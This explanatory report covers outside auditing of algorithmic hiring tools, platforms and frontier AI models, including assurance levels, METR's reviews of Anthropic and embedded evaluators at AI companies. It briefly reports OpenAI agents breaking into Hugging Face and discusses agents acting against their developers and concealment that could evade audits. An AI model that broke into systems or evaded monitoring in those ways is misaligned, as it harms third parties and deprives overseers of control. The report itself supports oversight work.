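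A right of access makes an audit possible but does not ensure that it is thorough. Platform auditors have broad legal rights to data, yet critics found little evidence that they had tested recommenders properly. In New York, some auditors could not get data they wanted because they had no such right. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A law could address both problems by giving auditors access and requiring them to publish which data they examined and which tests they ran.

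The regulator also has to know who is covered. The Commission publishes a list of the platforms it has designated, so anyone can see when an audit is missing. New York has no list of employers that use covered tools. It could create one by requiring each employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement confirming that it has an audit or explaining why it does not need one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend putting audits in a central public register, which would help people find existing audits but would not reveal the employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt. The AI Act may have a similar problem, because providers first judge for themselves whether their systems are high-risk.

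The penalties vary widely. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The AI Act allows fines on providers that breach their duties of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. New York's $1,500 a day is trivial for a large employer, though it could add up if the city counted each applicant as a separate violation. The law doesn't make clear whether it can.

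None of the studies shows that these audits have made hiring fairer or platforms safer. Wright and colleagues think no one can tell from the public record whether Local Law 144 has reduced or increased discrimination. Researchers in Gujarat could measure the effect on pollution themselves, but measuring the effect of bias audits would require hiring records from before and after the audits, including records from employers that never published an audit.

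## How are the most capable AI models assessed from outside?

Frontier models are much harder to assess than the sepsis model. An auditor can test a claim that the sepsis model catches 70% of cases because it does one job, in a fixed version, for a known kind of patient. A single frontier model may write software, answer medical questions and work as an agent inside the company that built it, and the company may change it every few weeks. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people will ask it to do.

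The risks also depend on how the company behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* divides them into four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor learns almost nothing about a company's security by testing its model. Thieves who copied the parameters could run the model without the filters the auditor had tested, and at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. An unreleased system can also do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

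### Why auditors should examine the whole company

An audit can be accurate about what it covered and still mislead people about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the company's best-behaved product and misses an internal tool with much wider permissions.
- The model stays the same, but the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.
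- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window helps to cause harm when it is part of an agent that chains many small actions together.
- The public service is well protected, but the servers that store the model's parameters are not.

The hospital faced a version of this problem when a sound model, a sound record system and trained nurses together produced poor care. A frontier company has many more parts, and outsiders do not know what most of them are. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the models and the systems around them together with the company's computing hardware, what it uses that hardware for, and how it makes decisions. Records of decisions can also help an auditor judge the other evidence, such as by showing who wrote a safety document and what pressure they were under.

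### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. At higher levels, the auditor has more access to the company and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Scope and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Deception it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks. The auditor can query several versions, switch safety filters on and off, and read some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Any deliberate concealment |
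| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, for months. Adds partial access to internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Long-running concealment and secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything, for several years. Adds white-box access to all models, and continuous access to internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sophisticated schemes that compromise the monitoring or involve collusion |
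| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously. Adds tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun a sample of the company's own tests, and so could catch a company that published only its best results. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy people who assume the company will cheat if it can. The paper suggests that governments might one day need AAL-4 to check compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

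When the paper appeared in January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. An AAL-3 auditor must be able to say that the company has not carried out a large training run in secret. This requires accounting for the company's computing power by checking what its chips were doing against records that nobody could have altered afterwards. The methods for this are immature. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to show that nobody had tampered with the chips, which could mean destroying some of them to look inside.

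AAL-3 also faces organisational obstacles, because it needs several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company, and an oversight body that can inspect their work. According to the paper, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the two highest levels. These sums are small for a company that spends billions on training, so cost is not a good reason to refuse an AAL-2 audit.

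Each level of the scale combines access, time, scope and independence, but in practice an assessor may have excellent access to one model for six weeks and no right to ask about anything else. A single high grade for that assessment would be misleading. The paper's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three research organisations that carry out outside assessments and would gain from more demand for them.

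### What the developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier models, describes a more limited role in its report on third-party assessment. Outsiders can do three things for a developer:

- Confirmation: they check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or following its reasoning from the results to the decision.
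- Robustness: they test the model with methods of their own, including attacks on its safeguards.
- Supplementation: they lend the developer expertise or extra staff.

Confirmation can expose serious mistakes. A reviewer might find that a test meant to show whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon measures only general knowledge of microbiology, or that the developer treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But as the Forum acknowledges, a reviewer who only reads documents learns how the safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work under attack.

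The Forum and *Frontier AI Auditing* disagree mainly over who decides what to examine. In the Forum's account, the developer engages assessors "where appropriate" and chooses the timing and depth. Outside assessment complements the company's internal processes but does not replace them. The Forum argues that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without common technical standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors be able to set their own criteria and widen the scope when they find a problem.

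The Forum is right about the shortage of assessors. Its approach is weakest where it suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, because the developer decides how far away the model is and may have misjudged the distance. An expert who designs a test for the developer, under its direction, is doing first-party work by ISO/IEC's definition, so supplementation is not independent assurance in any useful sense.

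### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. The most revealing review is *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. It concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the results.

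METR saw a private version of the August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material included test scores for unreleased models.

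METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger is high. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

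The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Progress that took a year at the earlier rate would then take about six months. At the ends of the range it would take about nine months or four, which would leave very different amounts of time for safety work.

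Outsiders can do little to narrow that range themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any unpublished information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

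McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies accelerate, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a second reviewer under the same restrictions. A second opinion would be particularly useful because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

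Earlier reviews involved less sensitive material. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage by AI and found Anthropic's redactions to it justified on balance. For the February 2026 report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version. The public is likely to see less of the evidence as reviews deal more with how a company makes progress.

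METR has also tried comparing companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR examined the risk that agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions, which testing a public product would not show. Some information was redacted, but METR considered none of it important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

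In the November review, the reviewer and the company both thought the current risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how this arrangement works when a reviewer thinks a model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Short visits leave outside reviewers with more material than they can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms came from the researchers.

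Embedding evaluators in AI companies for longer is meant to help. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to do this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | An approved team for six weeks from early December |
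| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
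| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and no results on internal-only models may appear |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes stronger terms for METR at Anthropic. The six evaluators have company computers and office space, and can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR keeps the embedded team's work from its own researchers on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors,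 but says it will generally try to share it when a risk assessment really needs it.

These terms apply to only some of Anthropic's evaluators. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, is in that tier. A reader therefore needs to know an evaluator's tier before taking its silence as a sign that it found no problems.

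OpenAI's agreements cover narrower questions. Transluce is unusually frank about its agreement, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because these may be OpenAI's most capable models and the public has no other way to test them. As a partial remedy, the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

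OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which makes tools for reading a network's internals, will supplement OpenAI's work more than assess it independently, because its help with monitoring training and correcting faults is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

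*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. To check that, an auditor would have to follow real decisions through the company, as the AALs require from AAL-2 upwards. By that standard, METR's work at Anthropic could reach AAL-2, while Transluce's six weeks of work are closer to AAL-1 with some better evidence. Neither could reach AAL-3 without white-box access to all of the company's models.

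OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is useful if a report describes a weakness that someone could exploit before engineers fix it, but a long delay could mean readers learn about a model only after the company has replaced it. In its own proposal, made the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR asked developers to allow timely publication.

These arrangements create less of a financial conflict of interest than ordinary paid audits. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though it accepts free access to their models, including for its research and engineering. Transluce is also unpaid, except that OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace costs.

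Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consultancy, to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that an evaluator not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but Faculty, the part of Accenture that leads the work, might become dependent.

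### Who may talk to the evaluators

Employees often know about undocumented problems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "tell you what you're missing". She also objected that assessors at OpenAI cannot read the company's internal Slack messages.

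Apollo Research may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish information it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

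The confirmation rule has a legitimate purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong. The approved list is harder to defend, because the employees with the most worrying information may be the least willing to let the company know they are talking to assessors. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. It also says that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

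A dispute over three dismissals has made the question more sensitive. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

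The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company needs rules about what its employees may share with outsiders, including evaluators it has invited. But employees who have seen colleagues dismissed after working with an evaluator will probably be more cautious, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Written rules on what employees may tell evaluators, with protection for anyone who follows them, would help both sides.

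### What the law requires of outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its new assessments support that pledge. The companies still decide whom to invite and on what terms. A company can also easily end a voluntary arrangement, as shown by Anthropic's refusal to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

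The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Companies can show compliance by following the Act's code of practice. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test these models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Only a few hundred people do this work full-time, so companies might often rely on the second exception.

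The code is voluntary, and a company that does not sign can try to show in another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on these companies in August 2026. Under the code, evaluators should have relevant expertise and protect confidential information, but they do not need a licence, and the company chooses them.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The law protects employees who report certain dangers to state or federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators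 among those recipients. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on incident reports and developers' published frameworks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* compares which risks these rules cover. All the rules fully cover information security. The EU code also fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, which the two state laws cover only in part. The code partly covers social effects such as addiction to AI, while the state laws leave them out.

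State authorities can sometimes obtain evidence that no evaluator can. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over internal messages, whereas Apollo Research can only report that OpenAI refused. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and evaluators are supposed to find problems earlier.

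Congress had not passed a law on outside evaluation of frontier models by early December 2026. The Next Web reported in October that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to be licensed. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides some state laws.

Licensing would let a government remove an evaluator that did poor work or concealed its findings, but it could also exclude good researchers from a very small field. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities. Congress has little time left in its current term to require any of this, because bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
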